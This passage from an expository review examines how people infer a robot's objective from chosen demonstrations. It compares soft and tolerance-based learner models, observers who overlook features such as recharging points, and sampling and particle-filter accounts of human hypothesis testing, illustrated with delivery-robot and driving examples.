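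Two rules and three measures make six combinations but only five distinct models, because both rules give the same likelihoods with the strategy measure. Misfit under that measure is either zero or infinite. The tolerance rule gives these a likelihood of 1 and 0 respectively, and so does the gradual rule, since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The strategy model also has no tolerance or sharpness to set.

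The measures disagree even in the delivery world. A mud penalty of 1 predicts the wrong route on the grid with the two-step detour, and a penalty of 5 does so on the grid with the four-step detour. Each misses by one point, so the two errors are equal when measured in reward. But a two-step detour typically takes the robot one square off the direct line and a four-step detour takes it two squares off, so an observer who goes by position finds the second error more obvious. An observer who goes by strategy sees only "through the mud" or "around it", and here she reaches the same certainty as the exact learner. She would do much worse in driving, because many objectives make the car merge behind and examples of merging behind can't help her tell them apart.

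In all five models, the observer must solve a planning problem for every candidate objective, as the exact learner does. She is imprecise only when she compares the solutions with what she saw. The program that chooses her examples must also solve these problems, but it can do so in advance. Once they were solved, Huang needed less than a minute per model to select a sequence of examples.

### Leaving the likelihood unnormalized

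In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use $e^{-\beta d}$ without dividing it by a sum over trajectories. They report that normalizing made very little difference in the driving domain. In the delivery world, the difference is visible but small. The table shows each learner's belief in the true mud cost after the original pair of examples and after the doubled pair.

| Learner | One patch, detours of 2 and 4 steps | Two patches, detours of 4 and 8 steps |
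|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerance of 1.5 points | 33% | 100% |
| Soft, normalized, sharpness 1 | 51% | 77% |
| Soft, unnormalized, sharpness 1 | 58% | 79% |

The unnormalized learner does better because she assigns a likelihood of 1 to any candidate under which the robot's choice was best, however narrowly. The true cost therefore keeps a likelihood of 1 on every grid, whereas the normalized learner gave it 0.73 or 0.88. The results for the learner with a tolerance differ most between the pairs. She learns nothing from the original grids, where every misfit is one point and so within her tolerance, but she becomes certain on the doubled grids, where every misfit is two points.

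Dropping the normalizer also changes some of the intermediate conclusions. After seeing only the two-step detour, the normalized learner assigns 49 percent probability to a mud penalty of 5 and 37 percent to the true penalty of 3, because a robot with a higher penalty would have taken the detour more reliably. The unnormalized learner assigns 42 percent to each. Her conclusions also don't depend on how many muddy routes the map contains, which fits an imprecise observer better than the normalized formula does.

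The misfit has to be measured as a shortfall from the best score, because using $e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}$ without a normalizer would give absurd results. The observer would learn nothing from the first example, since the detour costs 2 under every candidate. When the robot then waded through the mud, the likelihood would be highest for whichever candidate gave mud the lowest cost, and she would end up 87 percent sure that mud costs 1.

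### An earlier version for sorting pictures

Huang and colleagues took the practice of leaving the likelihood unnormalized from work on a simpler kind of teaching. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, wanted to train online workers to label images, for instance as butterflies or moths. Their learner has a set of hypotheses about what separates the classes. Each hypothesis $h$ gives an image $x$ a number whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the hypothesis's confidence. When the teacher reveals the correct label $y$ (plus or minus 1), a hypothesis that got it right keeps its weight. The weight of one that got it wrong is multiplied by

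$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, h(x)\, y}},$$

which is just under one half for a narrow mistake and close to zero for a confident one. The parameter $\alpha$ acts as the sharpness. As it goes to infinity, any mistake removes a hypothesis completely, and the learner becomes the exact learner of older teaching theory.

The individual learner in this model holds one hypothesis at a time and keeps it while it is right. When it fails, she switches to another at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Singla and colleagues proved that the probability that she holds a given hypothesis equals its share of the total weight.

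They also restored the guarantee for greedy selection, which can fail if a program maximizes a learner's confidence. Their program instead maximizes the total weight that the examples remove from wrong hypotheses, counting each hypothesis by how many images it mislabels. This quantity is submodular because an example multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the same factor whenever the learner sees it, and so removes less weight from a hypothesis that has little left. The same argument applies to the unnormalized soft learner for robots. The true objective always keeps its full weight, so raising the learner's confidence in it means removing weight from the others. Huang and colleagues claim the guarantee only for learners who eliminate candidates, but it also holds for their unnormalized gradual learners if we measure success by the weight removed.

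The program for the exact learner began with hard images near the boundary between the classes, where a single label can eliminate many hypotheses. The program for the soft learner began with easy images and moved on to harder ones, although nobody had specified that order. Easy images come first because wrong hypotheses fail on them by a wide margin, which is also why the doubled mud patches work better.

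Singla and colleagues then taught real workers three tasks: telling apart two invented insect species (780 workers), telling butterflies from moths (300), and spotting an endangered woodpecker (520). Workers taught with examples chosen for the soft learner labeled new images significantly better than untaught workers on all three tasks. They also did better than workers taught with examples chosen for the exact learner on the insects and the woodpeckers. Their advantage over workers taught with random examples was significant for the insects and fell just short of significance for the woodpeckers. This is decent evidence for using soft models to teach people, but the workers were learning to label images and saw the right answer after each guess. Someone watching a robot has a harder inference to make and isn't told the objective.

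### Softness in the space of weights

Lee and colleagues measure misfit in yet another place, as the distance by which a candidate lies on the wrong side of an example's half-space. Their likelihood is flat on the consistent side and falls off exponentially on the other:

$$P(\text{example} \mid w) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu \cdot w \ge 0\\ e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot w} & \text{if } \mu \cdot w < 0.\end{cases}$$

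The candidates $w$ lie on a sphere, the unit vector $\mu$ points straight into the consistent side, and $\kappa$ serves as the sharpness. The flat half resembles the unnormalized soft learner, who also does not distinguish between candidates that fit. Narayan later used the same update to generate one fixed course of lessons for all participants.

The two models make opposite predictions about the mud patches. Doubling the patches and the detours does not move the half-space, so Lee's learner updates her beliefs by the same amount for both pairs. Her softness represents uncertainty about where the boundary lies among the possible weights, not how clearly an example shows it. Lee's system accounts for how easy a demonstration is to follow with a separate rule, which favors visually simple demonstrations when the system has to repeat a lesson. A program built on the reward gap or on physical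 distance gets at least part of this preference from its learner model.

### Setting the sharpness

A sharpness of 1 in the delivery world was chosen for convenience, and nobody knows what value would describe a person. The value is also meaningless until the units of reward are fixed. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the robot's behavior unchanged, but it multiplies every gap in reward by ten, which has the same effect on a soft learner as multiplying the sharpness by ten. Ziebart and colleagues need no separate sharpness parameter because the overall size of the learned weights sets the sharpness. A model that fixes the sharpness has to put all the candidate objectives on a common scale, as Lee's does by giving every weight vector length 1. Otherwise it treats candidates with large weights as if the observer judged them more sharply. Physical distance avoids this problem because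 it doesn't involve the weights.

Huang and colleagues chose the sharpness and the tolerance by checking how different values affected the teaching program. A learner with too large a tolerance rules out almost no candidates and can't be taught, while one with too small a tolerance needs only one or two examples, like the exact learner. They reasoned that people can be taught but benefit from seeing several examples. For each model, they tried eleven values, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept only values for which the full sequence of examples raised the learner's belief in the true objective by at least 0.1 over the first example alone. From these, they picked the value that made the program show the most distinct examples.

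Choosing the parameter this way is reasonable for getting a working system when there are no data on people, but it is a weak way to model them. The choice used no human responses, so the parameter reflects the researchers' expectation that people need several examples. The procedure was designed to make the approximate models select several examples, so the fact that they do is not evidence for them.

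It also makes the models harder to compare. If one of them taught people poorly, the fault could lie in its measure of misfit or only in its sharpness. Huang and colleagues later found that a tolerance on physical distance taught people best, but they had tested each measure at only one setting. The natural remedy is to show people some examples, ask them to predict the robot's behavior, and choose the sharpness that makes their answers most probable.

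Singla and colleagues set their sharpness to 2, also without fitting it to people before teaching them. In simulation, a program that assumed any value from 1 to 5 taught learners with a true sharpness of 1, 2 or 3 about as well as a program given the true value.

### When the learner is more or less cautious than assumed

Huang ran a similar check for driving and found much less room for error. The simulated learners were either twice as cautious as the program assumed (double the tolerance or half the sharpness) or half as cautious. The program showed them the sequences it had already chosen for the original learners.

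The more cautious learners' belief in the true objective stayed close to zero whichever sequence they saw. The less cautious learners did well with any sequence chosen for an approximate learner who measured misfit in reward or in position, but they couldn't learn from random examples or from the single example that is enough for the exact learner.

The delivery world shows why a factor of two can matter so much. Halving the sharpness exactly cancels the benefit of doubling the mud patches and detours. The learner drops from 77 percent back to 51, and on the original pair from 51 to 39. The teacher could compensate in the delivery world by building grids with still more mud. In driving, the simulator limits how far the trajectories of two objectives can diverge, so there may be no environment that is clear enough.

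The procedure for setting the parameters probably made the driving result worse. It chose the value that required the most examples, which favored learners near the limit of what the program could teach. A learner twice as cautious would therefore tend to fall beyond that limit. The search also moved in steps of ten, which is coarse when a factor of two separates a learner who does well from one who learns nothing.

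The failure may be less serious than it sounds, for two reasons. Huang didn't compute new sequences for the cautious learners, so the simulation doesn't show whether examples chosen for them would have worked. The measure of success was also strict, since it was the probability a learner gave to the one true objective among 1,000 candidates. A learner who had narrowed the candidates to 100 objectives that all produce almost the same driving would give the true one a probability of 1 percent, but might still predict the car's behavior very well. Singla and colleagues measured how often their learners mislabeled images, which is more forgiving of such near misses and may partly explain why their method looked so much more robust.

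Given this lopsided result, a designer who has to guess the sharpness should guess low. A program that assumes people are more cautious than they are wastes some of their time on examples they didn't need, but one that assumes they are less cautious than they are may stop while they still can't tell the true objective from its rivals.

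## Observers who attend to only some features

The observers described so far differ in how carefully they compare trajectories, but they all consider the same features as the robot. A real passenger may not notice how sharply a car brakes, or may notice without suspecting that the car's objective penalizes sharp braking. Either way, she has to explain the car's behavior with the features she does consider, which can make her wrong about those too.

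### A detour past a recharging point

In the version of the delivery world that Lee and colleagues used, the robot also gains the equivalent of 3.5 steps by passing a recharging point. If a mud patch blocks the direct route and a four-step detour around it passes a recharging point, the robot takes the detour, because the detour's net penalty is only 0.5 steps (4 minus 3.5), compared with 3 for the mud.

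An observer who overlooks the recharging point concludes that the robot walks four extra steps just to avoid one mud patch. If such an observer is an exact learner, she rules out mud penalties of 1 and 3 and becomes certain that the penalty is 5. If she is a soft learner with sharpness 1, she gives a penalty of 5 a probability of 70 percent and the true penalty only 26 percent.

Each example like this multiplies the odds that mud costs 5 rather than 3 by about 2.7, so after three the soft learner is 95 percent sure of the wrong cost. She has no sign of the mistake, because she would expect the same detour if mud did cost 5. An exact learner who had already seen the robot take a two-step detour and refuse a four-step one would at least find a contradiction, since none of her three candidate costs fits all three choices.

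### What counts as learning the truth

Let $S$ be the set of features the observer considers and $M$ the set she misses. When the robot chooses $\xi^*$ over another trajectory $\xi$, let $\Delta_j = \phi_j(\xi^*) - \phi_j(\xi)$ be the difference in feature $j$. The robot's choice shows that

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j \Delta_j + \sum_{j \in M} w_j \Delta_j \ge 0,$$

but the observer leaves out the second sum and concludes that the first is at least zero by itself. In the recharging example, the choice shows only that the mud penalty and the recharging bonus add up to at least 4. (They add up to 6.5.) She takes it to show that the mud penalty alone is at least 4. The mathematics is the same whether she fails to see the recharging point or sees it and assumes that the robot doesn't care, because either way she gives it a weight of zero.

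This observer can't learn the robot's full objective from any set of examples, because it isn't among her candidates. Huang therefore counts her as having learned the truth if she has the right trade-offs among the features she shares with the robot. For the delivery observer, this means believing that a mud patch is as bad as three steps.

The right trade-offs don't always give the best predictions, though. Suppose every way around a mud patch passes a recharging point, and the observer ignores recharging points. If she thinks the penalty for mud is 6.5, she will predict each of the robot's choices correctly, but if she uses the true penalty of 3, she will wrongly expect it to refuse detours of four and six steps. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable, the variables correlated with it absorb its effect. The bias harms the observer's predictions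 only when she meets mud without a recharging point nearby.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose by missing features. If the robot's weight vector has length 1 and the learner simply lacks some of the features, their measure, the teaching risk, is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in M} w_j^2}.$$

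A learner who matches the robot on every feature she notices can still earn less reward than the robot, but the loss is at most $\rho$ times the distance between their feature totals. In the delivery world, the risk is 0.74 for someone who misses recharging and 0.64 for someone who misses mud. These values depend on the units and would change if the designers counted mud in half patches.

Haug and colleagues also proved that if the risk is above zero, the robot's best behavior looks suboptimal under every objective the learner can consider. The proof requires the achievable feature totals to form a region with a smooth boundary. The delivery world doesn't meet this condition because it has only a few routes, so the misled observer finds that a mud cost of 5 fits perfectly. Driving comes closer to meeting it, so an exact learner who misses a feature there may find that no objective fits the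 robot's behavior.

### Simulated viewers who miss a feature

Huang tested this in the driving simulator by showing different learners the same sequences the program had already chosen for learners who considered all five features. Some of the new learners ignored acceleration, so gentle and violent braking seemed equally good to them, and others ignored turning. Huang kept the other three features for every learner because they are fundamental to driving.

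These learners did much worse with every sequence. The exact learners almost never reached the truth, because they permanently rule out the true shared weights after a single example whose trajectory isn't optimal under those weights. The learners also no longer all did best with the sequences chosen for their own ways of inferring. The sequence chosen for a learner with a tolerance on physical distance held up slightly better than the others.

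Huang scaled four of the five features to run from 0 to 1. Among these, the two missing features, acceleration and turning, each had a weight of only 0.1 in the car's objective, compared with 0.5 for distance from the goal and 1 for deviation from the initial speed. Leaving out either one still changed the car's best trajectory in half of the environments that the program had selected for teaching. Most of these changes were small. Leaving out acceleration made the car switch strategy, such as from merging behind to merging ahead, in 21 percent of the environments, and leaving out turning did so in 14 percent. A viewer who registers only the strategy would therefore see misleading examples much less often than one who follows the car's exact path.

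Huang again scored learners by the probability they gave to the true weights, not by how well they would predict the car. Haug and colleagues measured reward instead, using simulated learners with randomly chosen views of a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features. The learners' results became more consistent as the teaching risk fell, but many did well even when the risk was fairly high. This happened especially when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner who knows of one good place then loses little by walking there. Missing a feature may therefore harm a viewer's predictions less than Huang's results suggest.

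### Why surplus features do less harm

Huang also simulated the reverse mistake, in which the car's objective left out acceleration or turning but the learners thought it might include them. The program chose new sequences for this simpler car, and they worked as well as when learner and car had the same features.

The difference arises because a learner who is missing a feature doesn't have the true objective among her candidates. If she instead considers a surplus feature, the true objective is still among them, with a weight of zero on that feature.

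The scoring was also lenient. Huang counted a candidate as correct if it had the right trade-offs among the features the car did use, whatever weight it gave to the surplus feature. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't care about recharging, but an observer believes that mud carries a penalty of 3 and recharging a reward of 3.5. Under this rule, her belief counts as correct. But on a grid with no mud, she would expect the robot to walk two extra steps to a recharging point, when it would actually go straight to its destination. Huang acknowledges that in practice a designer may not be equally happy with all of these candidates.

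### Did real viewers miss acceleration?

Huang suspects that some people in the driving experiment overlooked acceleration. The sequence that taught people best, which was chosen for a tolerance on physical distance, also worked best for simulated learners who ignored acceleration. People watched the car on video, where sudden braking is far harder to notice than it would be in a realistic simulator with force feedback.

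This is weak evidence, because it rests on a resemblance between two sets of results. Sequences based on physical distance also taught a wide range of simulated learners who noticed every feature, so their success with people may have another explanation. Their advantage among people over sequences based on other measures of misfit fell just short of statistical significance, and nobody asked the participants what they had noticed.

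Research on motion perception makes the guess more plausible. *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth* reports that researchers agree people find acceleration hard to judge, but that estimates of the smallest speed change people can see range from a 25 percent increase to a threefold increase. *Changing speed along the mental line* cites evidence that people perceive acceleration less precisely than speed. Pedestrians also overestimate how long an accelerating vehicle will take to reach them. None of this work used Huang's videos, in which the changing gap between the two cars gives the viewer another cue. An easy direct test would be to show people two clips that differ only in how abruptly the car brakes and ask whether they can tell them apart.

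### How many features people learn about at once

Psychologists have studied selective attention mainly with tasks in which people use rewards to learn which properties of a picture matter. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, proposed that the brain reduces such problems to the properties that predict reward. Their results suggest that a brain network that controls attention helps select these properties by trial and error.

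Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, measured how attention affects learning. Each of 25 people repeatedly chose among three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions affected the reward during any run of 25 trials. For example, choosing the picture with a wrench might earn a reward 75 percent of the time, and choosing either of the others 25 percent. The researchers measured attention with eye tracking and brain scans, then compared four models of how people learned. For 21 of the 25 people, the best model was the one in which attention influenced both their choices and how much they learned about each dimension from the outcome.

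People's attention also depended on what they had already learned. On 61 percent of trials, they attended most to the dimension containing the feature they valued most, compared with about a third expected by chance. If the same happens when people watch robots, someone who has learned from early examples that the robot avoids mud may look mainly at the mud in later ones and miss the recharging point.

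In *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, people learned nothing about icons they didn't need to attend to, even though these appeared with a reward as often as the icons they did attend to. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* summarizes research in which adults learning categories narrowed their attention to as few cues as possible, which sometimes made them less accurate.

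People can learn about more than one feature at a time. The participants in Leong's study were right to narrow their attention, because only one dimension mattered. Song, Baah and colleagues varied the number of dimensions that mattered in *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* (2022). Their 102 participants designed icons by choosing a color, a shape and a texture, and had 30 attempts per game to find out which choices raised the chance of a reward. In games where all three dimensions mattered, they earned on average 95 percent as much as a nearly optimal program. They earned more, and identified more of the rewarding features, when the researchers told them in advance that all three mattered. In games where only one dimension mattered, they credited irrelevant features more often when they hadn't been told this. Telling people how many dimensions matter therefore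 makes them less likely both to miss relevant features and to credit irrelevant ones.

These learners received a reward or not after every attempt, so they had regular chances to discover a mistake. Someone watching a robot sees only its choices. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) shows that even people who get feedback can fall into "learning traps", stable false beliefs that survive extensive experience. But these traps arise partly from the learner's own decisions about what to try, and a passenger watching examples that a program has chosen makes no such decisions.

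### Choosing examples for an inattentive viewer

If the robot's trajectory and every alternative have the same amount of the missed feature, the second sum in the inequality for the robot's choice is zero and the observer draws the right conclusion. In the delivery world, a designer can achieve this by leaving out recharging points, so that the examples vary only mud and steps, or by putting a recharging point next to the start, where every route passes it and gains the same 3.5.

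A teaching program could apply a looser test. For each environment, it would compute the robot's best trajectory with the full objective and again without the feature that viewers might miss, and keep the environment only if the two trajectories agree. In Huang's driving study, about half of the selected environments would have passed this test with either acceleration or turning as the removed feature. A viewer who misses the feature could then learn the right trade-offs among the others. A viewer who notices it would lose little, though the program would have fewer examples to choose from. Nobody appears to have tried this with people.

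Such examples protect the observer's beliefs about mud but teach her nothing about recharging, so she will still mispredict the robot when a recharging point makes a difference. To teach her about recharging, the robot needs to do something that the features she knows can't explain. On a grid with no mud, it will walk two extra steps to reach a recharging point. An observer who overlooks recharging gives this a probability of only 12 percent, whatever penalty she assigns to mud. In the models, a soft learner's beliefs don't change, because the detour is equally unlikely under all her candidates. A real person might wonder what she has missed, but models with a fixed list of features can't represent her noticing something new, so a program that relies on such a model will give this example no value.

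A designer can also point the feature out. *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation* is one example, and its title states the result. Asking people about a feature may work better than leaving it in plain view. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, a color predicted reward, and some participants had to report the color of a distracting item while others reported its location. The predicted reward led the color to capture attention only in the group that reported color. A teaching program could ask "Did the robot pass a recharging point?" after each example, although capturing someone's attention is not the same as teaching her what a feature is worth.

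Haug and colleagues let the teacher tell the learner about features directly. Their program repeatedly names the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, and then demonstrates the task. In grid simulations it worked much better than naming features at random, and nearly as well as a slower method that simulated the learner's progress for every possible choice. The program usually named the most valuable squares or the worst obstacles first. For someone watching a delivery robot who considered only the number of steps, it would name recharging before mud.

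They also found that the best behavior can be a poor demonstration for a learner who misses features. In their example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner registers only whether the robot is in the middle one. The robot does best by going to the right-hand end and staying near it. A learner trying to match this might go to the left-hand end, since both behaviors avoid the middle square. If the robot moves back and forth between the middle square and its right-hand neighbor, the learner's worst mistake is to do the same on the left, which loses much less reward. But like an exaggerated demonstration, this demonstration would teach the wrong weights to a viewer who notices every feature.

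Introducing features in stages is a gentler remedy. Lee and colleagues' lessons first trade off mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and then combine all three. The viewer has fewer things to watch at first, and recharging can't distort her estimate of mud while she is forming it. Staging could help less, though, if her habit of attending to what already seems important keeps her watching the mud once the recharging lessons begin. The experiment doesn't settle whether staging helps, because Lee and colleagues told participants which features counted before the lessons began, and compared different amounts of testing and feedback rather than staged and unstaged lessons. They also disguised the objects as arbitrary shapes and colors, so participants couldn't guess from a battery symbol that recharging was good.

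### Measuring what people notice in a robot

*Attune* (2026) recorded where people looked while they monitored two robots through six camera views. Participants concentrated on a few regions instead of watching all the views evenly. For each robot activity, the researchers divided its share of gaze shifts from one robot to the other by its share of the session's time. A ratio above 1 means the activity drew more looks than its duration would predict. Precise manipulation drew looks most reliably, but people differed enough that the researchers recommend calibrating to each person. Participants also commented aloud as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

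Gaze shows which part of a scene someone is watching, but not whether she thinks the robot's objective includes what she sees there. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) offers more direct evidence from people's comments about robots that were still learning their tasks. People described the robot's goals, its understanding of the task and its knowledge of its surroundings. One said that a robot wanted to push the box quickly. These comments show that people mention features like speed unprompted, but the study didn't measure which features of an objective they overlook. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally models a person who judges an AI system's behavior by a finite set of features. Those features represent what the person cares about, and the model doesn't specify which of a robot's features she would notice.

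No study appears to have fitted a model of attention to viewers and then used it to choose a robot's examples. Five features have only 31 non-empty subsets, so a program could use a viewer's predictions to estimate the probability that she is attending to each one. The program would need to choose its questions carefully, because a viewer who has never noticed recharging initially makes the same predictions as one who has noticed it but doubts that the robot values it. Their predictions should differ after both watch the robot walk two extra steps to a recharging point on a grid with no mud.

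## Observers who hold only a few hypotheses at a time

The robot's observers so far have kept every candidate objective in mind and adjusted each one's probability after every example. A person can do this with three mud costs, but could hardly do it with the 1,000 candidates in the driving study. Some psychologists have proposed that people consider only one or a few hypotheses at a time. If so, a person can miss the robot's objective even after seeing all the right examples.

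### Acting on a few samples

When there are too many hypotheses to list, statisticians replace the full posterior with a random sample from it, typically of hundreds or thousands of hypotheses. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) review evidence that people sample very few.

In one data set they discuss, more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories and then classified seven new items. The average answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule. But each person's seven answers were more consistent with one another than the model predicts, as if that person had adopted one or a few rules and applied them throughout. More people used the more probable rules.

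Guesses about everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, show a similar pattern. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that these guesses appeared optimal when averaged over many people, but that each person might have consulted only a small sample. They argued that a theory in which each person uses two samples is a different theory from the Bayesian one.

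Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples are often enough for a decision. Suppose someone must choose between two options, and the better one is correct with probability $p$. A perfect Bayesian picks it every time and is right with probability $p$. Someone who draws one sample and acts on it picks the better option only with probability $p$, so she is right with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

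If $p$ is 70 percent, this comes to 58 percent. If all values of $p$ from 50 to 100 percent are equally common, she is right 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the Bayesian and 50 percent for someone who guesses. Three samples would raise her accuracy only to 70 percent, and drawing them takes time that she could spend on other decisions. Vul and colleagues calculate that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, provided a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains. In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) also uses bounded rationality to account for the behavior of sampling models.

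This is an argument for acting on a few samples, as long as they come from the right posterior. It doesn't explain how a person gets such samples without first working out the posterior, or what she does with her old hypothesis when a new example arrives.

### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, propose that a learner holds one hypothesis and usually keeps it while it predicts what she sees. When it predicts badly, she draws a new one from the current posterior. Singla and colleagues used nearly the same model of the learner for teaching image labels.

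In a hypothetical crowd of 300 people watching the delivery robot, 100 start out believing that the penalty for crossing mud is 1, 100 that it is 3, and 100 that it is 5. The robot takes a two-step detour, which is a mistake if the penalty is 1. The 100 people who believed that each draw a new value, and about half get 3 and half get 5. About 150 people now believe each value, which matches the Bayesian answer of one half each, but nobody is undecided. If asked about a four-step detour, about half will confidently predict that the robot takes it and half that it doesn't, while 300 Bayesian observers would each have given even odds.

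The match also holds when evidence is only suggestive. The learner then keeps her hypothesis $h$ with a probability equal to its likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, and otherwise draws from the updated posterior. Let $Z$ be the likelihood of the new evidence averaged over her prior, which is also the chance that she keeps her hypothesis. The probability that she ends up holding $h$ is

$$P(h)\,P(d \mid h) + (1-Z)\,P(h \mid d) = Z\,P(h \mid d) + (1-Z)\,P(h \mid d) = P(h \mid d).$$

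The first term covers learners who already held $h$ and kept it, and the second covers those who gave up their hypothesis and drew $h$. A researcher who looks only at averages therefore can't distinguish this learner from one who weighs every hypothesis. The researcher can tell them apart by comparing successive answers from the same person, because this learner tends to repeat her earlier guess.

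Bonawitz and colleagues looked for this tendency in preschool children and adults. In their first experiment, 37 four- and five-year-olds and 60 adults guessed which colored blocks would light up when they bumped into each other. The participants then saw a red block bump into a yellow one, which ruled out 12 of the 16 possible rules, and guessed again about the pairs they had not seen. If people drew a fresh hypothesis every time, their second guesses would not depend on their first. In this experiment and two others with less certain evidence, both age groups' answers were consistent with win-stay, lose-sample.

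The strategy reduces how much the learner has to think but not how much she has to remember, because drawing from the current posterior requires everything she has seen, including examples from before her last switch. In a 1960s version of the theory, people forgot their past evidence and picked a replacement hypothesis at random. Later experiments found that this version described human learning poorly.

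### Order effects and differences between people

A particle filter needs less memory because it carries forward only a small set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) proposed it as an account of how people form categories. Each particle in their model is one way of grouping the objects seen so far. When a new object appears, the model places it in a group at random, favoring more probable groups, and never revisits earlier placements. Early objects can therefore commit the learner to groupings that later objects can't undo.

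Bayes' rule alone produces no order effect in this model, because the order of the objects doesn't change its result, but people do show one. In an experiment by John Anderson and Michael Matessa, 40 people studied 16 objects in one of two orders, which emphasized different features in the first eight objects. Everyone then received a sheet showing all 16 and divided them into two groups. Even with the full set in view, 25 of the 40 (62.5 percent) still divided them by a feature that the early objects had emphasized. A filter with a single particle did so in 63 percent of runs, and a filter with 100 particles in 52 percent. The single particle comes closer to the human result, but in a sample of 40 the two predictions differ by only four or five people.

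The single particle also explains why people given the same task learn differently. In experiments by J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, each category included an outlier that looked more like the other category. People misclassified the outliers at first and later got them right, some much sooner than others. Runs of the one-particle filter varied in the same way, because each run assigned objects to groups at random. An older algorithm that always chose the most probable group tended to stay with its first decision. Sanborn and colleagues compared the two at 80 combinations of parameter settings, and the one-particle filter fitted these experiments better at every one.

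The delivery world can show an order effect too. Suppose a soft learner with a sharpness of 1 picks one hypothesis after the first example, with probability proportional to her belief in it, and ignores later examples. If she first sees the two-step detour, she has a 49 percent chance of picking a mud cost of 5 and a 14 percent chance of picking 1. If she first sees the robot refuse the four-step detour, these chances are reversed. A soft learner who keeps all three hypotheses is 51 percent sure of the true cost, 3, after seeing both examples in either order.

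### When the true objective is missing

A small collection of hypotheses may not include the right one. If an observer draws five hypotheses at random from three equally likely mud costs, each draw misses the true cost with probability two thirds, so all five miss it with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{32}{243} \approx 13\%.$$

With one draw the probability is 67 percent, and with ten it is about 2 percent.

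Suppose her five draws are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. Under the soft likelihood, the robot's two-step detour shifts weight toward the 5s, and its refusal of the four-step detour shifts the same amount back. She ends where she began, with 40 percent of her belief on a cost of 1 and 60 percent on a cost of 5. Repeating the two examples a hundred times would change nothing, although together they point clearly to 3. Reweighting only multiplies the weights of hypotheses already in her collection, so it can't add 3.

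Sanborn and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their model samples something new for each new object. A robot's weights stay the same throughout, so a filter that estimates them needs another source of new hypotheses.

### Following a learner with a particle filter

Lee and colleagues use a particle filter to keep track of what a person believes about the delivery robot while a program teaches her. Each particle is a complete set of weights for mud, recharging and steps. The person starts with the assumption that steps are costly, and the filter then goes through the following cycle:

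1. The program turns each demonstration into constraints on the weights by comparing the robot's route with routes the person might have expected. A wrong test answer yields one constraint, from a comparison between her answer and the correct route.
2. It multiplies the weight of every particle by the likelihood described earlier, which is flat on the consistent side of a constraint and falls off exponentially on the other.
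3. If the total weight of all the particles is now below a threshold, it resets the filter.
4. Otherwise it rescales the weights to sum to one and checks how evenly they are spread. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples.

The reset handles evidence that conflicts strongly with the model. A low total means that almost no particles fit the latest evidence, for instance when the person answers as if mud carried no penalty after several lessons showing that the penalty is high. In the same situation, the exact learner would have no candidates left.

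To decide when to resample, the program computes the effective sample size from the rescaled weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Five particles of equal weight have an effective sample size of 5. If one of them holds 90 percent of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size drops to about 1.2, and the other four have almost no influence. Resampling draws a new collection in which heavy particles tend to appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. Copying by itself adds no new hypotheses and can leave the collection with too little variety, which Lee and colleagues also take measures to prevent. The effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. In the case with the draws 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, it returns to its maximum of 5 after both examples, even though the true cost is missing.

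To choose a demonstration, the program must estimate what the person expects the robot to do. Particles that lie close together usually predict the same route, so simulating her expectations under every particle would waste computation. The program instead resamples a copy of the collection to favor beliefs with more weight, then picks a few that are far apart, each time taking the particle farthest from those already picked. The largest distance from any particle in the copy to its nearest pick is then at most twice what the best possible selection would achieve.

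The program then works out the route the robot would take if each of these beliefs were true, and favors demonstrations in which the real route is different. For example, it might show someone who has seen only the two-step detour that the robot refuses a four-step one. It introduces one new constraint at a time, following the idea from education that a lesson should be neither too easy nor too hard for the student's current understanding.

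### A limited mind or a convenient computation?

Lee and colleagues present the filter mainly as a good way to compute. Huang and colleagues reweight a fixed set of candidate objectives, and Lee's group wanted resampling so that the particles could approximate the posterior more efficiently. Their resampling method also adapts the number of particles, whereas a person who can hold only three hypotheses would be limited to three however uncertain she was. Resampling and resetting are meant to prevent the errors, such as lost hypotheses, that make small particle filters interesting to psychologists. The model's psychological assumption is the soft likelihood, which would stay the same if a faster computer replaced the particles with the full posterior.

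The particles can also represent the program's uncertainty about a person who holds a single belief. This reading fits Lee and colleagues' description of each particle as a belief that the person might have. The same numbers could serve both purposes because, as Bonawitz and colleagues proved, the posterior also gives the probability that a win-stay, lose-sample learner holds each hypothesis.

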